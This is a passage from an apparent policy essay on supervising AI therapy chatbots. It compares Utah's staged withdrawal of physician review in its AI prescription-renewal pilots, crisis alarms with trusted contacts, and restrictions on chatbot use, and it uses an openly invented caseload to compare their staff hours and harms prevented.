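Another argument for requiring a therapist by default is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that an unsupervised product is safe before selling it. This is reasonable and answers much of Green's complaint, but only if evidence can eventually change the rule. Colorado's act sets no standard for reducing the therapist's role, so even a developer with excellent results would have to persuade the legislature to amend the law.

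### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

Utah has tried to write such a standard into its pilots. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically doesn't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's AI program can renew about 190 medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. It can't prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

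The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians do |
| --- | --- | --- |
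| 1 | First 250 patients | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Review every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first step, requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions and get the state's approval before moving on. It also removed two medicines, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

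In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the AI. The 97% figure, which Doctronic has publicised, therefore includes cases in which the first physician did not think the AI had enough information to renew.

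Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more cases. That would save work but reduce the safety margin, and reviewers would have to check the newly approved cases separately to see what had changed.

Nonalgorithmic reports later figures from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January to September, people made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 reviewed renewals with a safety concern, both physicians disagreed with the AI. If completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have left the first phase by then. The results so far therefore mostly cover AI with a physician's approval and provide little evidence about what happens once that approval stops.

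No adverse events appeared in Doctronic's data. After about three months, the state's update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also listed no serious safety incidents, but it reported no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Even a mediocre system would be expected to cause no serious harm over a few hundred renewals of familiar medicines.

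Agreement between physicians and the AI is also an imperfect measure of safety. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible benchmark, because no system can agree with two reviewers who disagree with each other. But the reviewers judge each case on what the AI collected. Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents don't show that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, so a physician and the AI could agree on a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also be too ready to accept it.

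A second pilot, with a company called Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). Doctronic would have missed the 98% target on either of its measures.

Even these targets can't rule out rare disasters. If the AI made a deadly mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the chance of there being none would be about 78% in the first 250 renewals and about 29% in the full 1,250. This matters more in therapy, where the harm drafters most want to prevent is suicide.

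Utah went further in October 2026, approving three more pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). When a pilot lets the AI start a treatment, the state usually has two physicians approve every prescription at first. The system returns to full review after a severe adverse event. A therapy rule should also require a return to full review after such an event, because software updates can make a chatbot worse after it has passed its tests.

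*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. Its design would be difficult to apply to therapy because a renewal is one decision that can wait for a physician, whereas a therapy session may contain thirty replies. Someone would have to join sessions live in the first phase and read transcripts in the second. In Colorado, a clinic could probably try this only under the act's research exemption.

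### Alarms and trusted contacts

A clinic could instead rely on software to call a person when something looks wrong. Sona's model caught every clear case in its test, so its true detection rate for such cases is probably at least 95%. It wrongly flagged only 0.6% of harmless conversations, but the test left out ambiguous ones, where a therapist would be most useful.

If 15 of 10,000 conversations involved a real crisis, those rates would still give 15 correct alerts and about 65 wrong ones. That may be an acceptable load for a clinician, but sending every alert straight to a client's mother would be much less acceptable.

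This is why OpenAI has people review each case in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. Before that review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert their chosen contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person themselves. The alert contains only the general reason and a request to check in, with no quotes from the chat. The user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

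This gives the user more control than China's duty to call a guardian, but it protects only people who opted in and had somebody willing to accept. The warning gives users a chance to seek help themselves, but they also learn from it which statements cause an alert. OpenAI's announcement contains no figures on how many crises the system finds or how often it is wrong. Human reviewers can stop false alarms, but they can't catch a crisis that the software never flagged.

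### Narrowing what the chatbot may do

The remaining alternative is to keep the chatbot away from situations where its mistakes would be worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm that is hard to undo. Its acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, allows prescriptions only for certain creams and gels and excludes children, pregnant patients and severe cases. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

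A therapy rule could limit a chatbot to fixed exercises for sleep or worry, and bar it from responding to questions about medication or suicide except by bringing in a person. It could also exclude clients with current suicidal thoughts, psychosis or an eating disorder, as some trials and products already do. Inspectors could check these limits more easily than a therapist's attention, by reading the clinic's admission rules and testing the software with forbidden topics.

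But screening depends on what clients disclose, and many people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. A client can also become suicidal after passing the screening. The people a clinic turns away are often those who most need care, so exclusion protects them only if someone else treats them. Otherwise they may take the same problem to a chatbot that doesn't screen its users.

### One caseload of 10,000 sessions

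The figures below describe an invented caseload, used to make these options easier to compare. None of them comes from a study of therapy chats, so the results depend on the assumptions and don't show how a real clinic would perform.

- A clinic has 1,000 clients, each of whom has ten fifty-minute chatbot sessions in a year.
- Without supervision, the chatbot would harm a client in 100 of the 10,000 sessions.
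- One hundred high-risk clients account for 50 of these harms, all with some sign of crisis. The other 50 harms come without such a sign.
- Therapists do no comparable harm in sessions they hold themselves, and no client leaves for another service.

In this example, a therapist who takes part in the conversation live is paying attention at 90% of the harmful moments, notices 60% of the harmful replies at those moments, acts in time on 80% of the replies noticed, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.35, twice the supervisor's rate in the first example, because taking part should help the therapist pay attention and act quickly.

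Under **staged withdrawal**, a therapist takes part in the first 250 sessions. Staff then read the next 1,000 transcripts within a day and 10% of the rest, spending 20 minutes on each. They notice 60% of the harms in the transcripts they read, and a follow-up call repairs 20% of those, so reading a transcript prevents 12% of its harms.

**Alarm with a clinician on call.** The software detects 90% of the harms that come with a sign of crisis and 20% of the others. The clinician acts in time on half of the detected harms, and 80% of those attempts succeed. The software also raises an alert in 2% of harmless sessions, and each alert takes 20 minutes.

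**Restriction.** A fifteen-minute interview with every client identifies 70 of the 100 high-risk clients and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 as high-risk. Therapists treat all 115 without the chatbot. Nobody supervises the other clients' chatbot sessions.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Harms prevented, out of 100 | Hours per harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live participation | 8,333 | 35 | 241 |
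| Staged withdrawal | 833 | 3 | 268 |
| Alarm with a clinician on call | 84 | 22 | 4 |
| Restriction | 1,208 | 38 | 32 |
| No chatbot, therapists hold every session | 8,333 | 100 | 83 |

Live participation takes as many hours as having therapists hold every session themselves, and leaves 65 harms that would not otherwise have happened. It makes sense only if the chatbot improves treatment enough to outweigh those harms.

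The alarm seems to need very little staff time because the 84 hours cover only the handling of alerts. If the clinic is open for 2,000 hours a year and the on-call clinician does nothing else, preventing each harm takes 91 hours. The result also depends heavily on the software. If it recognised only half of the crisis-related harms, the arrangement would prevent 14 harms instead of 22.

Staged withdrawal does badly partly because the table leaves out any improvement to the chatbot. If the first 1,250 sessions led to a fix that removed 30% of later harms, staged withdrawal would prevent 29 harms. The same fix would raise the number prevented by live participation to 52, since therapists in the sessions could report the fault too. But the fault would have caused only about four harms in those first sessions, and staff would have noticed about two, which might be too few for them to recognise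 a pattern.

Restriction works well here because I assumed that therapists treat everyone the clinic excludes. If half of those clients used an unsupervised chatbot with the same risk, restriction would prevent 19 harms instead of 38. Under my assumptions, combining restriction with an alarm would prevent about 47 harms and take roughly 1,275 hours. That is more harms than live participation prevents, in less than a sixth of the time. Therapists taking part live would need a catch rate of 47% to prevent as many.

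The comparison also assumes that the clinic can find 8,333 hours for live participation. With only 1,200 hours, it could hold 1,440 sessions and prevent 5 of the 14 harms in them. The rule's effect would then depend far more on what clients do in place of the other 8,560 sessions than on the therapists' skill. If they use no chatbot at all, the rule prevents about 91 of the original 100 harms, but they also lose any help those sessions would have given. If they all use an unsupervised chatbot that is just as risky, the rule prevents 5. If that chatbot is twice as risky, total harms rise from 100 to about 181.
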